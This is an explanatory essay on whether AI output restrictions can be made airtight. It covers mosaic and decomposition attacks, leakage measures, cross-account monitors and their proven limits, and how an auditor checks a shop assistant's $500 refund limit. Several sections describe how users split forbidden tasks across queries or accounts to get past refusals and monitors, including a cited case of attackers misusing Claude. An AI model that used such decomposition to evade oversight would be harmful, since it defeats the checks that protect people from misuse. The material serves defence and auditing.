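If each part of a forbidden output is permitted, a user can request the parts in separate conversations. A filter that checks one output at a time will allow them all, because it never checks the parts together. Glukhov and colleagues call this a mosaic prompt. A forbidden text can always be split into permitted parts, since every text consists of letters and a useful system must be able to output letters.

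In the worst case, two permitted outputs are enough to convey a forbidden one. If the quiz-show assistant that must not reveal that the answer is Canberra can say only "yes" or "no", a user can still identify the capital with eight well-chosen questions, because there are about 200 national capitals and eight answers can distinguish 2⁸, or 256, possibilities. The same approach works for any text that the model can turn into a string of ones and zeros. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that a restriction on outputs alone can rule out such leaks only if it permits a single output. Even that isn't enough if the system sometimes doesn't answer, because a user can then read silence as a second signal.

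The result assumes that the model can follow such instructions and that the user knows S and can ask anything. If the quiz assistant accepts only three approved questions, all about the broadcast time, its answers contain no information about Canberra.

### Measuring what the replies give away

Most useful systems give away some information about forbidden subjects, so a follow-up paper asks how much. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, compare a user's confidence in a forbidden answer before and after the conversation. If p is the confidence before and p′ the confidence after, the impermissible information leakage is

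p′ · log(p′ / p).

A contestant whose confidence in Canberra rises from 10% to 90% has gained 2.85 bits by this measure. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold but counts as only 0.03 bits, because the contestant's confidence is still very low. Expected leakage is this gain averaged over all the replies the system might give. The developer sets a limit ε, and the system must keep the expected leakage of each reply below ε for every question and every type of adversary considered.

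Over k replies, the paper proves that

total expected leakage ≤ kε + (a term for dependence between the replies).

The dependence term is necessary because two replies can together reveal a forbidden answer even if neither reveals anything alone. Suppose one reply is a random digit and the other is the last digit of that digit plus a secret one. Each reply looks random alone, so the leakage per reply is zero, but anyone with both can subtract to find the secret digit. The term is zero if the replies are independent once the forbidden answer is fixed.

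Glukhov and colleagues also describe a defence that meets the limit, ε. The system gives its real answer with probability t and otherwise returns something harmless, such as a blank. The developer sets t to ε divided by the leakage of the most revealing possible reply, up to a maximum of 1. If that reply would leak 2 bits and ε is 0.1 bits, then t is 0.05, and users get blanks 95% of the time. To keep total leakage over 20 independent replies at or below 0.1 bits, the developer lowers the limit per reply to 0.005 bits, and the system then gives its real answer only once in 400 replies.

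Honest users lose the same share of answers, because the system can't distinguish them from dishonest ones. The paper also proves that, under every defence that bounds leakage in this way, the system can give honest users less information the closer their questions are to the forbidden subject.

Even then, the defence doesn't support a claim that leaks are impossible, because it permits rare but complete leaks, like the average-based version of Anchored Decoding. With t at 0.05, one user in 20 gets the full answer on the first attempt. The developer also has to know the worst-case leakage over all possible questions, which is very hard to calculate for open-ended text.

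*Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) applies similar accounting to attacks in general. It measures the average information that one query reveals about whatever the attacker wants to know, and defines the minimum number of queries needed to bring the attacker's chance of failure below a chosen level. If each reply can leak at most 0.1 bits about a 16-digit number, regardless of what came before, learning the number with certainty takes at least 532 replies. The paper treats queries as statistically independent, an assumption that fails when a user bases each question on the last reply.

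### Does the person who assembles the parts gain anything?

Glukhov and colleagues raised an objection to their own mosaic result. A user who obtains a forbidden text by asking for its letters one by one must already know the text, so they learn nothing from the system. They concluded that developers have to assess the risk case by case.

The objection holds for letters that the user chooses. It doesn't apply to the quiz, where the contestant knows how to narrow down a list of capitals but not which capital is the answer. The knowledge needed to divide up a task can be much easier to get than the knowledge needed to finish it.

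Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested whether permitted answers can be combined into a forbidden one. They used 50 multiple-choice biology questions that well-guarded models refused and weaker models usually got wrong. When asked directly, GPT-5 answered 1.3% of them correctly, because it refused nearly all the rest. The researchers then had a small open model split each question into innocent-looking sub-questions, put them to GPT-5 and combine the replies. This method got the right answer 45.3% of the time, or 50.6% when the small model was trained to split questions better. The small model alone did little better than guessing.

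Guessing accounts for some of these correct answers, and 50 questions is a small sample, but the improvement is too large to dismiss. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect on longer tasks. Working alone, the open model gpt-oss-120b solved none of a set of hard computer-security exercises. It solved 36.7% to 40% when it divided the work among GPT-5.2 agents that didn't know the overall purpose.

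The objection is partly right. The 2025 study found that internet searches and unrestricted open models were enough for most tasks in older safety tests, so a guarded system would have added little, and restricting it would have prevented little. Splitting a question into smaller ones also gave worse results than asking the strong model directly, when it was willing to answer. A developer who relies on the objection should therefore measure what the likely user can do without the system, as *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* does by starting from the user's prior confidence.

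### Twenty-five refunds of $500

The objection does not apply to the refund assistant. Twenty-five permitted refunds of $500 make $12,500, and the customer needs no special knowledge to combine them, because the bank adds them up. The shop says the assistant "cannot refund more than $500", which is true of each request, but many people would take it to mean that a customer can't get more than $500 in total.

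Limiting a sequence of outputs requires some record of earlier ones. The shop has several options.

| Control | What it limits | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Total per order | Refunds on an order can't exceed its price | Undeserved refunds on many real orders |
| Total per customer | All refunds to one account | A person with several accounts |
| Rate limit | Refunds per day | A patient customer |
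| Records across sessions | Patterns that no single conversation shows | Accounts that nothing connects |
| Identity checks | How many accounts a person can open | Friends who cooperate, or borrowed identities |
| Total for the whole shop | Everything the assistant pays out in a day | Nothing above the total, but honest customers must wait once it is spent |

The limits on totals are exact rules, so the payment service can enforce them as firmly as the $500 limit. It has to check and update each total in a single step, because otherwise it could approve two simultaneous requests against the same remaining $500. With a limit of $5,000 a day for the whole shop, the assistant cannot pay out more than that, however many accounts a customer opens.

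A rate limit of one refund per customer per day only spreads the $12,500 over 25 days. It is still useful if somebody reviews the refunds each week and can stop them.

The total per order fits this shop best. It depends on what the customer bought, so opening another account or starting a new conversation doesn't reset it.

Similar limits work less well for information. Suppose an assistant that answers only yes or no allows each account 20 questions. Twenty answers narrow a 16-digit number from ten quadrillion possibilities to about ten billion, which is still far too many to guess. But three accounts together allow 60 questions, and 54 are enough to identify the number.

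### When nothing links the accounts

Several researchers have tried to detect people who spread a forbidden task over many requests. The 2025 benchmark tested a defence that stores up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and has a model judge them together. The benchmark measured how reliably the defence ranked harmful users above harmless ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the defence scored 0.86, compared with 0.71 for judging requests separately. Users could still weaken the defence by mixing in many innocent requests, which made false alarms more common.

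This defence also works only if all of a user's requests come from one account. Brown and colleagues reply that opening new accounts takes time and money, and that AI companies could check identities as banks do. Switching accounts may also look suspicious.

The 2026 study on monitoring pools evidence across accounts. It cites a real case in which attackers used Claude against thirty targets and split the work into tasks that looked innocent. Anthropic discovered the operation by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. The study's monitor groups similar requests from all users as they arrive. When a group collects enough suspicious requests, a language model reads them together. In simulated traffic, the monitor caught divided attacks about 30% earlier than monitors that read one conversation at a time, and it added almost no delay to about 99% of requests. The advantage shrank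 as harmless traffic grew.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, prove a limit on all such monitors. Suppose three accounts each ask for one part of something forbidden. Because any combining happens outside the service, its records are identical whether one person controls all three accounts or three strangers happened to ask. Even a more capable model could not tell the two cases apart by analyzing the records.

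The monitor can then stop the combination only by also turning away honest users. In the simplest case, one person makes a single attempt at a task, and every part of it has at least d lookalike requests from honest users. If the monitor blocks B honest requests on average, the lowest achievable success rate for the attacker is

1 − B/d, or zero if B is larger than d.

If d is 10, halving the attackers' success rate means blocking five honest requests for each attempted attack. The defender does better when honest users have long-standing accounts and attackers use new ones, because it can be stricter with new accounts. This advantage disappears if attackers can retry, since each refusal helps them find out what gets through. The defender never learns whether a refusal was justified.

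Sun and colleagues tested ten policies on 91 programming tasks. They allowed each policy to block at most 1% of the honest lookalike requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Every policy either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded these limits, including one that was given exact information about which part of a task each request would supply.

They conclude that a working defence needs something beyond the requests themselves, such as reliable links between identities, a cost for each new identity, or control over how people use the answers. The shop has that control over refunds, because all the money leaves through its own payment service, but not over information. A customer can get one part of an answer from the shop's assistant and another part from a different company's assistant, and neither company's records will show both.

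## How an auditor should check the claim

Each of the four restrictions can support an impossibility claim, but each has failed in practice because a premise did not hold. To check whether the shop's assistant cannot refund more than $500, an auditor therefore has to test each premise for this system. No published standard appears to set out such an audit. The steps below, including any recommendations without a named source, are inferred from the failures described so far.

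Official guidance covers part of this check. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) follows a five-step process that the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve, describes them, evaluates them in two steps, and assembles the results into a safety case. The paper's example deals mostly with safeguards that people can get round with enough effort, such as refusals and classifiers. The international standard ISO 42001 concerns how an organisation manages AI, so an auditor can't use it to judge whether a decoder works. Feakins and colleagues point out that developers of the most advanced AI systems have no equivalent of the detailed safety standard that car makers use. The auditor therefore has to take the requirement from the shop's own claim.

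### Rewriting the claim

"The assistant cannot refund more than $500" doesn't give the auditor enough to test. The shop should rewrite it with the forbidden output, the channel, the conditions and the period:

> From 1 January to 30 June 2027, the payment service will not carry out any single refund request from the assistant for more than 500 US dollars. This holds whatever the customer writes, the model outputs or any document contains, as long as nobody changes the service's limit check or gives the assistant another way to move money.

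This is much narrower than how most people would read the original sentence. It doesn't cover promises in the chat, the value of store credit or the total of several refunds. If the shop wants to make claims about those, it needs a separate statement and evidence for each.

Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies of safety cases and found that conditional claims like this one are the most common kind in AI. They give an example of an argument that controls restrict a capable system, which has three parts: the controls stop the system from using its dangerous capabilities, nobody will modify the system so that it can use them, and nobody will steal the model's weights (the numbers that training produces). A developer who claims that nobody can get a certain text out of a model needs the last part, but the shop doesn't, because a thief who had the weights would still have no key to the payment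 service.

### Listing the routes and the components

The auditor next lists everything that leaves the system, including outputs that nobody thinks of as outputs.

| Route | How it could matter for the shop |
|---|---|
| Refund requests | The amount may be too high or in another currency |
| Other tool calls | Store credit or a program may pay out money without a refund |
| Chat replies | The assistant may promise $800 |
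| Refusals | A refusal may ignore the schema and contain ordinary text |
| Error messages | A message may repeat a rejected request to the customer, who takes it for a decision |
| Logs | Another program may read failed requests from the log and send them again |
| Visible reasoning | The customer may see the model write that it owes them $800 |

When checking the rewritten claim, the auditor can set aside any route that cannot move money. A log usually can't move money, but it can if a nightly program reads the log and retries failed refunds with a key that has no limit. If the claim were about promises, the auditor would have to check nearly every route.

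The auditor also needs a list of the components that must work for the claim to hold. *The Constraint Tax* (2026), a study of structured output from small models, treats measured behaviour as a property of the model, prompt, decoding algorithm, schema and validation software together, so it stores the prompt, schema, software used and raw output for every test. An auditor who measures the assistant's error rate needs the same records.

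A claim that an assistant can't do something should depend on far less than a claim about what it tends to do. If the shop's payment service rejects every amount above $500, the claim that the assistant can't make a larger payment depends on that check, its settings, any currency conversion and the permissions of each account that can move money. It doesn't depend on the model or the prompt. An auditor can therefore test the claim quickly by checking whether it relies on the model's good behaviour. If it does, the shop is making a claim about what the assistant tends to do.

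### Obtaining the rule that actually runs

The developer's schema is weak evidence of what the decoder enforces, because a helper function may have deleted the limit before sending the schema. The auditor should record the request that reaches the decoding service and, where the engine allows it, export the compiled grammar.

An auditor may be unable to check the compiled grammar of a commercial service, because the customer never sees it. If the provider won't disclose the rule or the engine's version, the auditor can still test the service from outside but should not accept it as the component that makes a larger refund impossible. The shop then has to rely on the check in its payment service, whose code it can show the auditor.

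When a vendor's test report uses the word "sound", an auditor has to find out which kind of error the vendor counted. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) reports "soundness bugs" in existing decoders, but its examples are decoders that block tokens they should allow, or that never finish preparing a simple grammar. Those faults make a product worse without letting a forbidden refund through.

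### What a proof can cover

Once the auditor has the rule, they can settle some questions completely with mathematics. For example, they can determine whether a regular or context-free grammar can produce any string from a forbidden set, provided a finite automaton can recognise that set.

Here is a small invented case. A shop has a limit of $5 and lets the assistant put an amount inside any number of matching square brackets, as in 3. The brackets can nest to any depth, so the rule is context-free. Somebody has translated "no amount above 5" as "no digit above 5", and the decoder runs this grammar:

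- A Refund is an Amount, or a Refund inside brackets.
- An Amount is a Digit, or a Digit followed by an Amount.
- A Digit is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5.

The forbidden set contains every string with an amount above 5. An automaton with three states can recognise it. The automaton starts in Clean, where a zero or a bracket keeps it, a digit from 1 to 5 moves it to Nonzero, and a digit from 6 to 9 moves it to Over, which it never leaves. From Nonzero, a bracket returns it to Clean and any digit moves it to Over, because a nonzero digit followed by another digit makes at least 10.

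The algorithm works out which moves each part of the grammar can cause:

1. A Digit can move the automaton from Clean to Clean, from Clean to Nonzero, or from Nonzero to Over.
2. An Amount can make the same moves. Because it can also be a Digit followed by an Amount, it can go from Clean to Nonzero and then to Over.
3. A Refund can be an Amount, so it too can go from Clean to Over.

The grammar can therefore produce a forbidden string. Tracing the moves back gives an example, "10", a $10 refund when the limit is $5.

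Suppose the shop corrects the rule so that an Amount is exactly one Digit. A Refund that starts in Clean can then end only in Clean or Nonzero. Brackets don't help an attacker, because the opening bracket leaves the automaton in Clean and the closing bracket returns it there. Further brackets add no new moves, so the algorithm stops. It has shown that none of the infinitely many strings in the grammar is forbidden, which testing could not show.

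The method rests on a 1961 construction by Bar-Hillel and colleagues, which Pasti, Opedal and colleagues (2022) call a classic result in *On the Intersection of Context-Free and Regular Languages*. It shows that the strings shared by a context-free language and a regular language form a context-free language, and a program can check whether that language is empty. Mündler, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) use the construction in *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars* to check, during generation, whether a half-written text still has a legal completion. An auditor can replace the set of possible completions with the set of forbidden strings to check whether the grammar allows any of them.

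The computation is manageable for a refund record. If the grammar has V symbols and the automaton has Q states, the check considers at most V × Q² moves, or 27 in the example. The number of rules to combine can grow with Q³. Mündler and colleagues reduce the work by building only the parts of the combined grammar that can produce a string, and their program returns such a string when it finds one.

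If the decoder's grammar and the shop's specification are both context-free, no algorithm can determine for every such pair whether everything the decoder can write lies within the specification. Nor can any algorithm always determine whether two context-free languages have a string in common, a problem that *Regular Separability and Intersection Emptiness are Independent Problems* (2019) describes as "well-known to be undecidable". A program can still test strings one by one, and it will eventually find a forbidden string that the decoder can write if one exists. If none exists, the program may run forever without establishing that.

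The auditor can often avoid the problem, because most prohibitions that matter to a shop, such as a ban on amounts above a limit, define a regular set even when the permitted records don't form one. The shop can also cap how deeply records nest, which makes the specification a regular language.

A proof can cover more than the grammar. *Cross-Dialect Generalization Without Retraining* (2026) sketches a proof that every finished output of its decoder will pass a separate validator, which checks that a program defines each name before using it. Maghera and colleagues checked the core theorems about their decoder in Rocq, a program that verifies proofs step by step. This makes a mistake in the reasoning unlikely, but the software customers run may still differ from the design in the proof. Lee and colleagues therefore ask for evidence that the verified model corresponds to the implemented system.

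### Testing the decoder without the model

The auditor has to establish that correspondence through inspection and tests. The simplest tests use known cases. For the $500 limit, the decoder should allow 0, 499 and 500, and block 501, 5000, −1 and 5e3, which is a legal way of writing 5,000 in JSON. The auditor can run these tests without a model by feeding each string to the decoder token by token and checking the mask, trying "5000" both as a single token and as several.

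Testing known cases only reveals faults that somebody thought of. To find others, the auditor can replace the model with a source of random tokens and leave the rest of the software unchanged, so that the system picks at random from the tokens the mask allows at each step. This can expose a decoder that permits forbidden outputs. Tests with a good model can miss that fault because the model may avoid those outputs itself, especially if it recognises the test.

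Random outputs reveal a missing limit far more often than a well-behaved model's outputs do. Suppose the decoder has lost its limit of 500 and allows any whole number without leading zeros, with one token per digit. A random amount has at least three digits with probability 9/10 × 10/11 × 10/11, or about 74%, and 96% of those amounts exceed 500. About 71% of random outputs therefore break the limit, and the chance that ten of them all stay within it is about four in a million. The well-behaved model from the earlier example, which exceeded the limit once in 10,000 requests, would probably complete 1,000 tests without revealing the fault.

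Random testing is less likely to find narrow faults. If the decoder's only error is allowing one extra zero after "500", the random source produces 5000 only once in 440 outputs on average, so a test of 1,000 outputs would miss the fault about 10% of the time. In a record with 20 fields, the chance of reaching a particular fault may be tiny. The auditor should therefore also start random runs from chosen places, such as just after "500".

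Picard's *Comparing the Quality of Structured Generation Engines*, from .txt, is the closest published test. It compared the masks of three engines at 431,966 points in records for up to 5,047 schemas. Where the engines disagreed about a token, an engine that had accepted it continued the record alone, using only tokens its own mask allowed, and a separate validator checked the finished record. If the record was invalid, the engine had allowed something it should have blocked.

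| Engine | Schemas it failed to compile | Tokens wrongly allowed | Tokens wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| dotjson | 403 | 0 | 0 |
| llguidance | 424 | 429 | 1,470,773 |
| XGrammar | 38 | 3,417,108 | 90,877 |

The maker of dotjson ran this test and decided which departures from the JSON Schema standard were deliberate and didn't count. It excluded more than three million for each engine, including its own. The method also can't find an error that all three engines share, and it followed only one path through each schema, so dotjson's count of zero errors is a lower bound. But if an engine completed a record by its own rules and the record then failed validation, that is direct evidence against the engine, whoever ran the test. XGrammar's result fits the earlier finding that it accepted many schemas without fully enforcing them.

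Comparing engines helps only if they run different code. According to the Guidance project, which develops the llguidance engine, llguidance now also runs inside vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp and several other programs, so two products that agree may be running the same code.

After decoding, separate validation software should check each finished request against the developer's original schema. A validator that reads the compiled grammar instead would miss any mistake made in translating the schema into that grammar. The validator should also be tested on cases with known answers. The Python validator in Picard's test doesn't check formats such as dates unless the user adds extra programs, so by default it would accept "2026/05/26" where a schema requires a date with hyphens.

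A validator can also be the main safeguard. *Good-Enough Structured Generation* let models write freely, validated their output and returned any errors for another attempt. This covered 95% of 9,558 real schemas, compared with as little as 50% for popular constrained decoders, and usually took one to three seconds longer. The shop can accept that delay for a refund. If it withholds every request that fails validation, its claim can rest on the validator.

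### What zero failures are worth

Suppose the auditor sends 10,000 requests, chosen at random from the kind the shop normally receives, and none breaks the limit. The true failure rate may still be above zero. The largest rate p that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one at which 10,000 successes in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.03%.

If n tests produce no violations, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is roughly 3/n. After 10,000 such tests, a shop that handles a million requests a day could still see 300 violations a day. The auditor would need about three million tests without a violation to lower that bound to one a day.

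Even this assumes that the tests are independent, that they resemble real requests, and that the system stays the same. It doesn't apply to the random-source test, because customers' requests don't produce random tokens. Those runs are for finding faults, and their failure rate doesn't predict how often the system will fail in real use.

Small samples can make an argument look more precise than it is. Lee and colleagues illustrate their method with a system for assessing government tenders, tested on 200 synthetic cases. Two human reviewers were inconsistent 3.0% of the time, and a human paired with an AI model 2.8%. If these are percentages of cases, the difference is less than half a case. This result may be enough to show that the new system isn't much worse, but not that it is better.

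The bound also doesn't apply to deliberate attackers, because they don't pick requests at random. If one request in a billion gets past the limit, ordinary customers may never send it, but an attacker who finds it can send it repeatedly.

Clymer and colleagues' 2025 example measures how much effort such people would need to get past the safeguards. Members of a red team try to get a set of forbidden requests through, and a curve for each member shows how many requests succeeded after a given number of hours. The testers must be more competent on average than the people the safeguards are meant to stop, and they keep testing after release. A similar team could spend a week in a copy of the shop that uses fake money. If the team finds no way around the shop's limit, its operators will have learned how hard the limit is to evade for people with those skills. Finding a route missing from the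 auditor's list, such as a discount tool that can also pay customers, would probably be more valuable.

### Combined outputs

The rewritten claim covers only single requests, so it meets premise 5 (permitted outputs do no forbidden harm when someone combines them) as long as the shop doesn't present it as a limit on totals. If the shop also claims a limit on totals, the auditor should test sequences of requests: two refunds of $400 on a $500 order, two simultaneous requests, a refund followed by store credit, and requests from the same customer using a new account.

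To check a claim about information, the auditor would have to estimate how much each reply reveals and how many replies one person can collect. Nobody can be confident of having listed every covert channel, so the auditor can usually endorse only a limit on what leaks through the known ones.

### Updates and reopening the audit

An audit describes the system only as it was on the day of the audit. Guidance reports that OpenAI launched its structured-output feature in August 2024 and had switched it to the llguidance engine by May 2025. The switch let the feature support a wider range of schemas, but it also meant that test results from 2024 were evidence about a different decoder.

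Lee and colleagues describe a pattern for safety cases that must remain valid when the system is updated. A formal procedure controls each change, tests compare the new version with the old one, and monitoring figures must stay within limits the developer set in advance. Each piece of evidence is labelled with its date and the version it describes. Few developers seem to work this way. At most 10% of the studies Lee and colleagues reviewed linked claims to monitoring after release.

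The shop and the auditor should agree beforehand on the events that reopen the audit. For the refund claim these would be:

- a change to the payment service's check, its settings or its currency conversion
- a new tool, key or permission for any account that can move money
- a new program that reads the assistant's requests or logs
- a sudden rise or fall in the number of requests that the check rejects
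- any refund above $500, or a test that fails
- the end of the period in the claim

A new model isn't on the list. If the claim depends on the payment service, the shop can change models every week without reopening this part of the audit. The shop would have to reopen it if the claim depended on the decoder, because a new model may come with new tokens or a different engine.

The shop should also send the payment service a $501 request from a test account every day and raise an alarm if it goes through. This would catch an unnoticed software change like Tessa's within a day. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer has a month to respond when the estimated risk rises towards its limit. That makes sense for a claim that risk is low, but a single violation disproves a claim of impossibility, so the shop should switch refunds off until it knows the cause.

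### What an outside auditor needs to see

A person who can only chat with the assistant can disprove the claim but can't confirm it. To confirm it, an outside auditor needs the source code and settings of the limit check, a list of every account and key that can move money, the rule the decoder runs, the version history, and a test system. Clymer and colleagues require the safeguards in a test to be no stronger than the ones in use, so the shop's test system can't contain a check that the live one lacks.

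The auditor also needs raw records, because a summary may leave out failed or interrupted runs. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* was published with its raw outputs, a locked database of results and the scripts that regenerate every table. A shop can't publish its customers' conversations, but it can give an auditor the same kinds of material under a confidentiality agreement.

Lee and colleagues propose that government bodies or accredited third parties validate safety cases, and that a registry store the approved versions so others can trace changes. Smaller companies would gain most from this scheme if it also covered their model and decoder suppliers, which no single small company has the leverage to inspect. For now, a company has to treat anything a supplier won't disclose as an assumption, and the auditor should record it as one in the report.

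### Doubts about the argument

The evidence still has to form an argument. Habli and colleagues put controls such as monitoring and human oversight in an argument about the whole system, separate from the argument about the model, and the refund limit belongs there. Lee and colleagues note that such claims suit deductive reasoning, in which the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Their example is that a system without external network access cannot send sensitive data out. This reasoning holds only while its premises are true, and Anthropic found that a test environment that was supposed to be offline had an internet connection.

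An auditor should therefore write down a specific reason to doubt each premise, which safety engineers call a defeater, and try to remove it.

| Premise | Main evidence | A doubt to remove |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Exact forbidden output | The rewritten claim | Does every request state its currency? |
| 2. Permitted set excludes it | Proof from the rule | Does conversion from pounds happen after the check? |
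| 3. Mechanism enforces the rule | Source code, known cases, random runs | Do all the payment servers run the same version? |
| 4. No way round it | List of accounts and keys | Does a retry program use its own key? |
| 5. Combinations | None needed for single requests | Will customers read the claim as a limit on totals? |
| 6. Same system in use | Version record, daily $501 test | Can staff make an emergency change outside the procedure? |

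Confidence in the argument falls with each premise it needs. If the auditor is 95% sure of each of the six premises and the doubts are independent, the probability that all six hold is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. If the doubts are related, it could be as low as 70%. The 95% figures are judgements, so the result shouldn't appear on a certificate. But the calculation shows that six premises which each seem fairly safe can make a shaky argument, and that the auditor should spend the next hour on the weakest premise.

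The audit could still become the kind of paperwork exercise that critics of safety cases warn about. One warning sign is evidence presented without an argument for why it is sufficient. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template for advanced AI for this reason, because it links evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks.

Feakins and colleagues discuss a more basic objection by Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who thinks that safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case consists largely of collecting evidence about risks, from the start of development. Both have a point. People who must defend a conclusion tend to look for evidence that supports it, but a developer that collects test results without stating a claim can decide afterwards what they prove.

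An earlier proposal was to have a second team write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that its inventors meant it to replace safety cases, and that authorities including the UK Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected it. A list of defeaters is more modest and keeps some of the benefit, particularly if the shop pays someone outside the project to add to it. Self-deception is also less of a danger with the refund claim than with a claim that an AI system is safe in general, because anyone can say in advance what would prove the refund claim wrong.

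### What the shop may say

The auditor should end with a claim that the evidence supports. No standard ranks such claims, so the order and the verdicts here are inferences from the cases above. The order is approximate because some claims are about attackers and others are about ordinary use.

| Wording, from strongest to weakest | Evidence it needs | Can the shop support it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Nobody can get more than $500 out of the assistant in any form." | Control over every route, including promises, and proof of who owns each account | No |
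| "The assistant cannot pay out more than $5,000 a day in total." | An exact total in the payment service that covers credit as well as refunds, a full list of accounts and keys, change control | Yes, if it builds the limit |
| "The assistant cannot make a single refund of more than $500." | Inspection and tests of the payment check, a full list of accounts and keys, change control | Yes |
| "The decoder cannot write a refund request for more than $500." | The rule that actually runs, a proof about it, tests of the engine, a fixed version | Only if it can inspect the engine |
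| "Skilled testers spent 200 hours and found no way past the limit." | Records of the testers' skills, the routes they tried, the version and the date | Yes, until the system or the methods of attack change |
| "We are 95% confident that fewer than 0.03% of ordinary requests break the limit." | At least 10,000 representative requests without a violation | Yes, but only for ordinary use |
| "We have told the assistant not to refund more than $500." | The text of the instructions | Yes, but it is no evidence that the assistant obeys |
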